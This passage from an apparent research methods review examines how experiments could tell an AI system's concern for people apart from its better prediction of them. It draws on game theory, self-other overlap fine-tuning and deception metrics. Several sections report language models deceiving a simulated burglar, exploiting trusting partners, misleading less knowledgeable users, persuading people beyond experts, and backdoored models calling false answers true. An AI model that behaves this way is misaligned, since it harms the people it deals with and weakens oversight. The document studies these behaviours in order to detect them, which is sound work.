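Foresight can also make an agent seem more concerned for its partner than it is. With a weight of 0.3 on the partner's payoff, an agent that considered only the current round cooperated 47 per cent of the time with a tit-for-tat partner, which copies the agent's last move. An agent that looked two rounds ahead cooperated 95 per cent of the time, because it could foresee that the partner would copy a defection. To measure the weight, experimenters should therefore use single rounds or the giving choices described earlier. Those choices can also test for spite by letting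 an agent give up some of its own payoff to reduce its partner's. Spite is hard to detect in the prisoner's dilemma, where agents with a negative weight on the partner's payoff defected together in 100 per cent of rounds and merely selfish agents did so in 99.9 per cent.

### Concern that depends on the partner

An agent can avoid being exploited if its concern varies with what it learns. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, published in 2025, call their version the Bayesian Reciprocator. With two players it maximises

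*U* = own payoff + *b* × partner's payoff

where *b* is the agent's current belief that the partner is a Bayesian Reciprocator too. In terms of the welfare weight, *λ* = *b*/(1 + *b*), so it runs from 0 for a partner who is certainly of another type to 0.5 for one who is certainly of the same type. The agent starts with *b* at 0.5, which is a weight of one third.

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns deciding whether to give up 1 point so that the other gets 3. Bob, a Bayesian Reciprocator, gives whenever *b* exceeds one third. If Alice moves first and keeps her point, Bob concludes that she is probably selfish and stops giving. If she keeps it after Bob has kept his, she may only be retaliating, so he judges her less harshly. To tell these cases apart, Bob has to model what Alice believes about him. The simulations avoid an endless regress by computing what an outside observer would conclude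 from everything both players have seen.

This design removes the trap in the prisoner's dilemma. Evidence that the partner is cooperative raises *p*, which makes defection more tempting, but it also raises the weight. If the agent thinks its partner is as likely to share its type as to cooperate, it cooperates in a single round whenever that probability is above about 0.38.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated populations of ten, in which players tended to copy whoever earned most. Every interaction was a new game with its own payoffs. Selfish players won when each pair met only once or twice, but from three meetings onwards the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type. With nine meetings, it remained the most common as long as fewer than 30 per cent of actions were mistakes. Simple strategies such as tit-for-tat could not play these changing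 games. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, they stopped sustaining cooperation once mistakes exceeded about 10 per cent.

The paper describes the agent as a "parochial cooperator" because it values only players it recognises as its own kind. This would cause a problem with people that the simulations, which had no human participants, could avoid. A person who is confused or has a different idea of fairness might act in ways the agent classifies as selfish, and it might then stop valuing that person's welfare. The agent is also least forgiving at the start, when it has little information. Its theory of mind determines how much weight it gives to others' welfare, so an experimenter cannot vary the two independently to test understanding against concern.

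### Guilt

Another way to discourage defection is to have agents punish themselves for it. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) studied this in simulated populations playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* published the work in 2025 as *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*. An agent prone to guilt loses some of its payoff after it defects, and in some versions it then switches to cooperation. Some agents feel guilty whatever their partner does, while others feel guilty only if their partner does too, and lose additional payoff for the effort of finding out.

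Guilt that ignores the partner reduces an agent's payoff less, but leaves the agent open to players who defect without remorse. This is a serious handicap when any agent can meet any other. When agents interacted only with their neighbours in a network, guilt-prone agents formed clusters that protected them, and they dominated across a wider range of payoff losses from guilt. An AI system that deals with a succession of strangers has no such neighbours, so it may not have this protection.

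Cimpeanu and colleagues gave their agents fixed rules of conduct, but a developer could also build guilt into the choice by subtracting a penalty *γ* from the payoff of defecting. A selfish system would then cooperate in a single round when *γ* > 1 + *p*. This is the earlier condition with *γ* in place of 5*λ*, so a penalty of 1.5 produces the same behaviour as a welfare weight of 0.3, including the exploitation of trusting partners. To tell the two apart, the experimenters can double the person's payoffs and leave the system's alone. A system that weighs the person's interests will then cooperate more, because the person has more to lose, while a system with a fixed penalty won't change.

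### Instructions to be fair or selfless

Developers can tell a language model how much to value other people. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 10 dollars and the other accepts or refuses. In their version, a refusal led to a new offer, and both players got nothing if they had not agreed after five rounds. Prompts made each player greedy, fair or selfless, and some players also had to reason about their own mind, the other player's mind or both. Six language models played 2,700 games, always against copies of themselves.

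The instructions usually produced the intended strategy. In their opening proposals, fair players chose a fair strategy in 848 of 900 games, greedy players chose a greedy one in 896 of 899, and selfless players chose a generous one in 740 of 899. But greedy proposers ended up with only 60 to 64 per cent of the money on average, whereas Yadav and colleagues had expected a greedy person to claim at least 70 per cent. They suspect that training to please human raters made the models too cooperative to play the part fully, but they did not test models without that training.

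The paper also reports that reasoning about minds brought the players closer to human norms, but this result is weaker. Most of the effects of reasoning disappeared in an analysis that accounted for similarities between games from the same simulation, while the effects of the greedy, fair and selfless prompts largely remained. The researchers took the ranges they used as human norms from earlier literature, and no humans played the games. Other experiments have tested fair, selfish and cooperative personas with people.

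When a system divides a fixed sum and the other player cannot refuse, moving one dollar to that player changes *U* by 2*λ* − 1. The system therefore keeps everything if its welfare weight *λ* is below 0.5 and gives everything away if it is above. No value of *λ* makes it prefer an even split, which requires some other motive, such as a dislike of unequal shares. Experimenters should therefore not expect prompting a system to be fair to have the same effect as raising its welfare weight.

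A prompt of this kind also tests obedience as much as concern for others, because a model that plays a selfless partner will play a greedy one when prompted to. If a company wants its system to look after strangers even when a user would rather it didn't, it needs a treatment that still works when the instructions change.

### Self-other overlap

Self-other overlap fine-tuning changes the model itself, without training it on examples of good behaviour. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on brain research. People who have performed acts of extreme altruism show unusually similar activity in the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy, when they are in distress and when others are. People with psychopathic traits show less of this overlap when they see others in pain. These findings are correlations,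 so they don't show whether increasing the overlap would make anyone kinder.

The training data are pairs of prompts. In one, the model has the goal of stealing an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob has that goal and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The wording is otherwise almost identical. The researchers ran the model on both prompts, recorded its activations at one layer, and adjusted a small set of added weights to reduce the mean squared error between them:

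*L* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*<sub>self</sub> − *a*<sub>other</sub>)²

Here *a*<sub>self</sub> and *a*<sub>other</sub> are the *n* activations on the two prompts. The loss is zero when the model processes both prompts the same way at that layer.

In the test, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. One room holds a cheap item and another an expensive one. The model's goal is to steal the expensive item and stop others from stealing it, and Bob asks where it is. Sending him to the wrong room counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues trained three open models with five random seeds each and tested every trained version on 250 examples with new items and rooms. They also tried other scenarios, including a treasure hunt in which Bob asks for directions to the treasure and an escape room in which he asks for directions to the key.

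| Deceptive answers, before → after training | Mistral (7 billion parameters) | Gemma (27 billion) | CalmeRys (78 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar scenario | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 2.7% |
| Seven reworded versions, average | 56.7% → 12.4% | 98.4% → 9.9% | 100% → 0.8% |
| Escape Room | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
| Treasure Hunt | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |

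Asking the untrained models to be honest made almost no difference. Mistral still deceived Bob in 73.2 per cent of cases, and the others deceived him every time. Training had little effect on general ability. On a standard test of conversation scored out of 10, Mistral stayed at 7.3, Gemma fell from 8.8 to 8.4 and CalmeRys from 9.0 to 8.5. The effect on deception does not always carry over to scenarios outside the training. Both larger models transferred it perfectly to Treasure Hunt, but the smallest failed there completely.

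The manipulation check gave a mixed result. Averaged over one type of layer, the difference between self and other activations fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys, but stayed at 0.527 in Gemma. The researchers then measured Gemma's attention layers and found a fall from 11 to 7.7. Measuring attention layers is reasonable because the training acted on one, but the researchers chose this measure after the first had shown no change in Gemma.

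The researchers also checked whether the models could still tell themselves from Bob after training, since a model that couldn't would be useless. In a scenario called Perspectives, the model and Bob each find the same kind of object in a different room, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. Mistral and Gemma were right every time after training and CalmeRys 95 per cent of the time, so the models had kept Bob's knowledge separate from their own. The scenario does not test whether they could still separate Bob's wants from their own, which matters more for concern for others.

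### Concern or a learned answer

In the burglar scenario, Treasure Hunt and Escape Room, Bob wants the same item as the model. A model could therefore get a perfect score without giving any weight to Bob's interests, if it has learned either to answer Bob as it would answer itself or to name the room with the valuable item whoever asks. The first explanation is likely, because the training pushes the model to process "suggest a room to Bob" as "suggest a room to yourself".

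The models' explanations offer little help in interpreting the results. The two larger models were told to reply with only a room name. Mistral gave reasons, and in one published example it directs Bob to the espresso machine because "the plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others". It does not mention that Bob would benefit in either published example. It is also unclear how much the high rates of deception before training reflect the models' dispositions, since the prompt includes an instruction to keep the item from others. Deception may have fallen partly because the models stopped following that instruction.

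The evidence for something broader is that the larger models' behavior transferred to new wording and that training never rewarded an honest answer. A rule about burglars and rooms would not obviously extend to a key in an escape room, but a slightly more general rule would.

A second experiment used two small agents that move around a plane with a real goal and a fake one. Only the blue agent knows which is which, and the red agent follows it. The researchers first trained a deceptive blue agent by rewarding it when the red agent came close to the fake goal. They then continued training with the same reward, but added a loss that made the blue agent's activations similar whether or not the red agent was nearby. Another term preserved its skill by keeping its movements close to those of the original agent. The retrained agent behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive.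 The similarity between these activations also identified which of the original agents was deceptive, with 94 per cent accuracy using 100 to 500 episodes and 100 per cent using 500 to 1,000.

Ignoring others is a much simpler mechanism than empathy, and it would explain both findings. An agent whose activations are the same whether or not anyone is nearby ignores others and goes straight to the goal, and the red agent benefits by following. An agent with no reason to lure anyone can also ignore the red agent, which would give it a high overlap score from the start. Ignoring the red agent is harmless in this game, but if the red agent needed the blue one to wait or turn back, the same training might make the blue agent less helpful.

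Small changes to the burglar scenario would separate these explanations. Suppose Bob has come for the plastic fork, while the model itself would still choose the espresso machine. The model would send him to the espresso machine if it treats Bob as itself or always names the valuable item, and to the fork if it gives weight to what Bob wants. The experimenters could also offer the trained model the giving choices that measure *λ*, which involve no rooms or burglars. They could compare it with a model that had the same amount of training on pairs that differ only in a name, such as Bob and Oliver. If overlap training produces concern, the trained model should give up more points for its partner than the comparison model.

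## Choosing the task, the human partners and what they are told

To distinguish greater concern for a person from better understanding of that person, experimenters need at least one task in which the system must give something up to help and better prediction gives a selfish system no reason to do so. They also have to plan what to tell participants, because people's beliefs about a machine affect how they treat it.

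### What each task can reveal

The table compares the usual tasks by what a selfish system would do if a treatment improved only its understanding of people.

| Task | A selfish system that reads people better will | Does more cooperation show concern? |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | Behave as before | Yes, unless it is a trained habit |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round | Still defect | Yes, unless it is a trained habit |
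| Prisoner's dilemma, repeated | Cooperate for as long as that pays | No |
| Stag hunt | Hunt the stag with people it expects to join in | No |
| Overcooked with a shared score | Get in the way less and score more | No |
| Negotiation | Find better trades and drive harder bargains | Only in part |
| Open conversation | Give better-fitted answers, or flatter | Only if helping has a cost |

In the dictator game, one player divides money and the other can only receive it. When the system divides the money, it has no action by the other player to predict. The giving choices that measure the welfare weight *λ* are a version of this game.

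In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a system that gives some weight to the person's interests still bases its choice partly on what it predicts the person will do. Experimenters can remove the need for a prediction by having the person move first and showing the system that choice. If both players have to move at once, they can ask the system for its prediction along with its choice. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, did this with human players. Nearly half expected cooperation and cooperated, and around a quarter expected defection and defected. The others either expected cooperation and defected, which is exploitation, or expected defection and cooperated anyway. Collecting the same data from an AI system would show whether a treatment had changed its predictions or how it acted on them. A language model may also recognise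 the game and give a textbook answer, so experimenters would do well to vary the story and the payoffs.

Repeated dilemmas are closer to ordinary life than single-round ones, and they show whether cooperation survives a mistake. Adding one round with a new partner, which the system is told is the final round, shows whether it was cooperating only to avoid retaliation.

The stag hunt is a poor test of concern, but it is useful alongside the dictator game. More concern should change both how often the system hunts the stag and how much it gives away in the dictator game. If a treatment changes only how often it hunts the stag, the treatment has probably changed the system's predictions about its partner.

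In Overcooked, a video game that researchers have adapted for experiments, two cooks share a kitchen and prepare dishes against the clock. They normally also share one score, so the system loses nothing by helping, and a higher score may show only that it has learned to keep out of the way. If each cook instead earned points only for the dishes it served, the system would give something up by handing over the last clean plate, and experimenters could count such concessions. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a driving experiment by Shirado and colleagues (2023) that tracked concessions in this way. Pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles, with or without automatic braking and steering. By following who gave way from round to round, the researchers found effects on reciprocity that they would have missed by measuring only immediate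 performance.

Negotiation mixes shared and opposed interests. Suppose a person and a system have to divide four apples and four oranges. An apple is worth 3 points to the person and 1 to the system, and an orange is worth 1 to the person and 3 to the system. An even split of both fruits gives them 8 points each. A system that works out what the person likes can offer all the apples and keep all the oranges, for 12 points each. If it also works out that the person would settle for 9, it can keep one apple and get 13. Their combined score measures how well they found good trades. How they divide the points is harder to interpret, because a system that lets the person have more may be considerate or may be bad at bargaining. Telling the system the least that the person will accept makes bad bargaining a less likely explanation.

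Most people use AI systems through open conversation, but it is the hardest task to score because it doesn't define what either side stands to gain. Experimenters can create a conflict of interest, for example by giving the system points for selling an expensive phone contract to people who would do just as well with a cheap one. They should then record which contract each person bought and how satisfied the person felt.

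### Who receives the machine's earnings

These games give points to a machine, which has no obvious use for them. If nobody receives the machine's earnings, a person who defects when it cooperates gains 2 points and deprives no one. Defecting is then not unkind, and the person faces no dilemma, even though the payoffs still look like a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters also need to specify which payoff is the system's own, because a welfare weight has no meaning otherwise.

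*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) measured how much people's decisions about dividing money depend on who the recipient is. Of the 1,198 people recruited, 899 made decisions. The experiment randomly varied who their partner was and what participants learned about the partner's earnings. Each decision-maker chose 30 times between two divisions of money, one of which was better for them. Some played the dictator game, while others played a game in which the partner first decided whether to let them choose.

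| Partner and recipient of its earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| Human | 29.9% |
| Machine, earnings go to another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine, earnings go to its programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine, no information about earnings | 14.5% |
| Machine keeps its earnings | 13.4% |
| Machine, nobody receives its earnings | 9.4% |

Putting a machine between two people reduced generosity somewhat, but removing the human recipient reduced it far more. The researchers also estimated *λ* in people, as the weight participants gave to the partner's payoff when they themselves were ahead. It was 0.35 for a human partner, about 0.25 for a machine whose earnings went to a human, and close to zero in the other three groups. Participants in those three groups also stopped returning kindness.

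Von Schenk and colleagues reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier studies. In 132 of them, participants were told nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings. In 14 they were told that the machine earned the money, in seven that it went to an uninvolved person, in five that nobody received it, and in two that it went to the programmer.

People seem to fill this gap with whatever belief suits them. Among those who had played without information, 41.9 per cent believed that nobody received the money. In a separate group of 150 people who only read the instructions, and so had no selfish choices to excuse, 18.2 per cent believed this. Some of the apparent prejudice against machines in earlier experiments may therefore come from a convenient belief that nobody receives the money.

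Experimenters testing a social toolkit should pay the system's earnings to a real person, such as another participant, and tell all participants so, whichever version of the system they play with. They also need to check that the system doesn't give its own account of who benefits. Von Schenk and colleagues looked at how chatbots responded to a question about buying their premium versions. Replika, a companion chatbot, encouraged the purchase and indicated that it would benefit personally, while ChatGPT replied that it would not. If a toolkit made a system talk more about its own wants, people might share more with it for that reason alone.

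### Telling people that the partner is a machine

People often cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine, which researchers call the *machine penalty*. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of this belief from the effect of the machine's behaviour. As Yasseri and colleagues recount, participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when people were told they were playing with a bot. A system can therefore become better at cooperating without people cooperating with it more once they know it is a machine.

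One possible reason is that people expect the machine to defect. Karpus and colleagues (2021) describe another, which they call algorithm exploitation, in which people are more willing to take advantage of a cooperative machine than of a cooperative human. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate and still feel little obligation to cooperate in return. If so, a treatment that makes a system more reliably kind could lead some people to exploit it more. A follow-up study, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found that such exploitation does not occur in every culture, so experimenters should recruit participants from the countries where people will use the system.

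The penalty also depends on the task. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined experiments that compared human partners with machines that performed equally well. People behaved less prosocially towards the machines by about two thirds of a standard deviation, for example by sharing less in dictator games. In strategic economic games, the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant. This makes sense if many people cooperate in strategic games partly out of self-interest, because that motive doesn't depend on whether the partner is human. The researchers searched the literature in February 2024, so their results do not cover newer language models.

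In a group, whether a bot is labelled as a human or an AI may make no difference. Mutzner and colleagues analysed the choices of 236 people playing in groups of three humans and one bot. About half the groups believed the bot was another human, and the rest knew it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four. Each token in the pot returned only 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it, so a selfish player would keep everything, but the group earned the most if everyone gave everything.

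People in the two conditions contributed almost the same amount. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, and the 90 per cent confidence interval excluded differences of more than 4 tokens. Their contributions depended instead on what they and the rest of the group had given in the previous round. The researchers chose their equivalence test after registering the study, but the narrow interval makes a large effect of the label unlikely in this setting.

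The setting could explain why these results differ from those of Ishowo-Oloko and Karpus. Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the AI had contributed. Their own contributions followed a similar pattern whether the bot gave all its tokens in every round or none. If people barely responded to what the bot did, they had little reason to respond to its label. Players who withheld tokens from the AI also withheld them from two humans, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma with one partner, a player can see who made each move and can exploit a machine without hurting another person. The make-up of the group may also matter. Mutzner and colleagues note that Makovi and colleagues (2025) found a machine penalty when participants believed that all their partners were machines. Showing some groups each player's contribution and other groups only the total would test whether feedback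 explains the difference.

A game that hides the difference between a bot that gives everything and one that gives nothing would probably hide the effect of a social toolkit too. A toolkit trial should therefore pair each person with one system and show both players every move. The simplest policy is to tell all participants truthfully that their partner is an AI. People will usually know this when they use the system outside the trial, and telling everyone means that any machine penalty applies to both versions. False labels are also hard to keep credible. In the group experiment, 44 of the 236 participants doubted that the group was exactly as described.

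Telling participants truthfully that their partner is an AI could hide a real difference between the two versions of the system. If hardly anyone cooperates with an AI in the chosen game, neither version can do well. A small pilot would show whether cooperation is that low. If it is, the experimenters could add groups in which participants know only that their partner may be a human or an AI.

### Machines that always cooperate

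If people exploit kind machines, a machine that always cooperates might make them less cooperative. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024; published in *npj Complexity* in 2026) studies a related question in a computer model with no human subjects. Each of its 1,024 players has a fixed probability of contributing to a common pot. Over 10,000 generations, the probabilities that earn the most points spread through the population, with occasional random changes.

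The players meet in groups of five. Each player can put 1 point into a pot, which is multiplied by *r* and divided equally among the group. A player who contributes gets back *r*/5 points from that contribution, so contributing raises their own score only if *r* is above 5. Hintze and Adami then replaced some of each player's neighbours with AI agents and compared three policies for the agents.

Agents that always contributed did not change how cooperative the players were. The agents benefited contributors and free-riders equally, so the threshold stayed at 5, and below it the players still kept their points. When each player could decide how often the agents around it contributed, the players evolved to free-ride more deliberately, making the agents contribute while keeping their own points.

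Agents that copied the player changed the calculation. If a fraction *ρ* of a player's four neighbours are copying agents, a decision to contribute puts 1 + 4*ρ* points into the pot instead of 1. Contributing therefore pays when

*r* ≥ 5/(1 + 4*ρ*)

The threshold falls from 5 to about 1.7 when half the neighbours are copying agents, and to 1 when all of them are. Selfish players then contribute because it earns them more.

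The "human players" in *Can AI make society less selfish?*, Michigan State University's press release about the work, are simulated. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that emotions and social norms also influence real people. Their agents copy the other player's choice without error and in the same round, but a real system would have to predict the person's choice or copy an earlier one, as tit-for-tat does.

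The model gives experimenters a reason to record how a system responds to defection. A system that places a high, fixed weight on others' welfare resembles the agents that always contribute, and it gives a selfish person no reason to start cooperating. A system that reciprocates does provide a reason, but reciprocating is not evidence of concern for others, because the copying agents reciprocate without giving weight to anyone's interests.

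### When simulated partners are enough

A *simulated partner* is a program, usually a language model, that stands in for a human participant. It can play thousands of games overnight, and experimenters can give both versions of a system exactly the same partner. Because they write the partner's instructions, they know its assigned goals and can check the system's inferences directly. Nobody loses money or gets hurt if the system exploits its partner. Human groups are much harder to manage. Of the 310 people who began the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, only 246 finished the group game, because when one person left, the session ended for everyone in the group.

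Researchers can also base simulated partners on human data. Von Schenk and colleagues trained a program on the choices of people who had played a game with other people, and used it to predict how a person with a given age, background and set of opinions would have played. Such a partner can resemble people in that game, but the data do not show how people would respond to an AI system with new social or empathy mechanisms.

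Language models can substitute for human partners in any game, but they may not play as people do. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which models' strategic choices shifted with context and GPT-4 sometimes failed to update its beliefs from simple patterns. More capable models may avoid such failures, but this would not necessarily make them better substitutes, because a substitute has to make the mistakes people make.

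A simulated partner also has no money at stake, and it may not share people's attitudes to machines. The experimenters could instruct it to care less about machines, but they would then be assuming the size of the machine penalty instead of measuring it. If the system and its partner run on the same language model, the system may predict its partner unusually well, which would exaggerate the benefit of a theory-of-mind treatment.

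Even people may not accurately predict their own behaviour when they only imagine an encounter. In the meta-analysis by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, people who imagined an interaction held machines less responsible than humans for what happened, while people in real-time interactions showed no significant difference. The comparison is imperfect because the imagined interactions took place online and the real ones in laboratories. It is still a reason for caution about language models, because much of their information about people comes from what people write.

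Simulated partners are enough when the claim is only about how a system treats a specified kind of partner, such as whether it exploits one that always cooperates. They can also help find faults before anyone interacts with the system. Real people are necessary when the result depends on how people react, including whether they trust the system, exploit it and end up better off. Whether a toolkit makes a system more cooperative with people depends on those reactions, so at least the main comparison between the two versions needs human participants.

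After that comparison, a team can use simulated partners to explore variations of the same task if the toolkit made the same difference with them as it did with people. Matching people's average rate of cooperation is not enough, because half of each group might cooperate with the control system but only the simulated partners might cooperate more when the system has the toolkit.

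## Deciding in advance which results are good and which are alarming

Suppose people and AI systems play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with the payoffs given earlier. In the control group, the system and the person average 2 points each per round. In the treated group, where the system has a social toolkit, the system averages 3.2 points and the person 1.4. A team that had chosen the joint total as its measure of cooperation would report a success, because the total rose from 4.0 to 4.6, even though the person is 0.6 points worse off.

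The following mix of outcomes would produce these averages:

| Share of rounds | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 35% | 32% |
| Only the person cooperates | 10% | 40% |
| Only the system cooperates | 10% | 4% |
| Both defect | 45% | 24% |

The total rises because the pair earns 5 points when one player cooperates and the other defects, but only 2 when both defect. A cooperation rate that pools both players' moves is just as misleading. It rises from 45 to 54 per cent because people now cooperate in 72 per cent of rounds, even though the system's own rate has fallen from 45 to 36 per cent. Other mixes fit the same averages, but the treated system cooperates in at most 38 per cent of rounds in all of them.

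*Exploitation* is a result in which the system gains by leaving the person worse off than in the control condition. An unequal split alone does not count as exploitation. If the treated system averaged 3.2 points and the person 2.4, the system would have taken the larger share of a gain, but both would be better off than in the control condition.

People's average payoff can also rise mainly because defectors gain. Suppose the system from earlier with a welfare weight of 0.3 plays with 100 people, 60 of whom cooperate. When a theory-of-mind treatment lets it read 80 per cent of them correctly, their average payoff rises from 0.40 to 2.04 points, but 78 per cent of the gain goes to the 40 defectors. Experimenters should therefore report the payoffs of trusting people separately. They need to identify these people before the game, because the treatment may change how people play.

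### What to record

The team should record the person's payoff, the system's cooperation rate, the concessions each side makes, how accurate the person's beliefs are afterwards, and how the system behaves once cooperation is no longer rewarded.

A concession is a choice that gives up points so that the other player can gain. The team should add up the points given up instead of counting concessions, since a system might hand over six plates worth 1 point each in Overcooked and then take an order worth 10. Recording both sides' concessions also shows whether the system has become more generous or has only made the person more generous.

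Experimenters can measure people's beliefs about the system by asking them after the game what it knew, who received its earnings and how likely it would be to cooperate in another round. In the example above, the treated system cooperates in 36 per cent of rounds. If people put the chance at 70 per cent, they have badly overestimated it, and the team should look for the cause in the system's messages.

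Experimenters can make defecting score higher than cooperating by lowering the chance that the game continues after each round. Against the retaliators described earlier, cooperating scores higher only while that chance is above one half. At 0.4, a player who always cooperates earns 5.0 points on average over the whole game and one who always defects earns about 5.7, so a selfish system should switch to defecting.

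A system that keeps cooperating may care about the person, or it may just have a habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests language-model agents in a game where a group tries to collect enough money to avert a shared loss. A prompt that gives the target and the number of rounds can suggest an equal split, and agents that reproduce this split look cooperative on the usual measures. Varying the stakes helps expose this habit. Offering the system a chance to give up 3 points so that a partner gains only 1 would also help. Accepting would make sense only with a welfare weight above 0.75, so a system that accepts is probably following a habit.

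The system may also have no stake in its points. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that a number in a prompt is not a stake unless it persists across interactions and limits what the agent can do later. Experimenters could let the system's points carry over and require it to spend them on moves in later rounds.

### Measuring deception

A system can mislead someone without lying, for example by leaving out an important fact. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared five measures of deception in conversations between language models. Depending on the task, the speaker tried to persuade a buyer to view a house, gave nutrition advice, collected for charity or bargained over items. Another language model judged each message or estimated what the listener believed. Twenty people also rated 60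 of the conversations for deception.

| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of the speaker's messages that the judge calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Deception rating | The judge's average rating of the messages, from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |
| Falsehood count | Share of the messages that the judge calls false | 0.61 |
| Deceptive regret | Average change in the listener's beliefs per message, in either direction | 0.74 |
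| Belief misalignment | Average movement of the listener's beliefs away from the truth per message | 0.79 |

Belief misalignment compares the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation:

*M* = (*D*<sub>after</sub> − *D*<sub>before</sub>)/*n*

Here *n* is the number of messages from the speaker, and *D* is the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth, summed over the relevant facts. If a house has no garage and the buyer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance it has one, that adds 0.5 to *D*. A positive *M* means the listener ended the conversation further from the truth.

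Suppose the house is also small and on a quiet street, and the buyer starts at 50 per cent on whether it is large and whether the street is quiet. After four messages, the buyer is 90 per cent sure that the house is large and that the street is quiet, and still undecided about the garage. The truth about the street has cancelled out the lie about the size, so the distance is still 1.5, as it was before the conversation, and *M* is zero. Deceptive regret is 0.2 if each belief changed only once, but it would be the same if both statements had been true. An experimenter should therefore report belief misalignment for each fact and focus mainly on the facts that affect the person's decision.

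Belief misalignment matched the human ratings best, but with 60 conversations its lead over deceptive regret could easily be chance. The study also used a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs, whereas researchers running a trial with people can ask participants what they believe.

The deception results also show why the choice of task matters. After instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score for belief misalignment, a measure of deception from 0 to 1, rose from 0.20 to 0.67 when it acted as a house seller. When it gave nutrition advice, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.33. A toolkit might likewise make a system more honest in one setting and less honest in another, so at least one task should reward the system for misleading the person.

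Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a smaller Llama model to sell houses without misleading the buyer. It scored 0.11 for deception, against 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, but its reward on the task was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.53. A drop in reward may therefore result from greater honesty.

None of this separates deception from honest error, because a system that wrongly believes the house is large misleads the buyer just as much. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their own answers were to be true and how firmly they could defend them. When models gave deceptive answers, they often rated them as unlikely to be true but said they could defend them firmly. A low truth rating was a useful warning sign even when nobody had asked for a falsehood. It distinguished deceptive answers from others with a score of up to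 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it can fail, because some models trained to answer falsely after a hidden trigger also rated those answers as true.

When readers compared pairs of deceptive answers, they said in 78 per cent of the comparisons that they would be more likely to follow the one the model had rated as easier to defend.

### Better prediction with more deception

A treatment that improves theory of mind could make a system better at choosing whom to deceive. The evidence is indirect. Street cites research in which language models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less knowledgeable or less able to evaluate the answers. A system with a better model of each user could do the same more precisely.

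One alarming result in a trial would be that the system's predictions become more accurate while people's beliefs become less accurate. To distinguish deception from error, an experimenter could give a randomly chosen half of the participants a document that lets them check the system's claims, and tell the system who has it. A system that is merely mistaken will mislead both groups at first, whereas one that tells falsehoods mainly to people who cannot check them is adapting to its audience. Gong and colleagues found that ethics scores fell after theory-of-mind training in simulated counselling. A similar fall would be a reason to run this test before the main trial.

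### Persuasion against the person's interest

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems can be very persuasive, based on four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In one experiment, AI systems and elite debaters tried to change people's views on British policy questions. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they had chosen the questions and prepared for them. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

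In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the advantage seems to come from writing more. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A toolkit that makes a system write longer messages could make it more persuasive without improving its understanding of people, so experimenters should check message length before attributing any gain in persuasiveness to theory of mind.

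People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. The effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but a purchase or a signature may be hard to undo by then.

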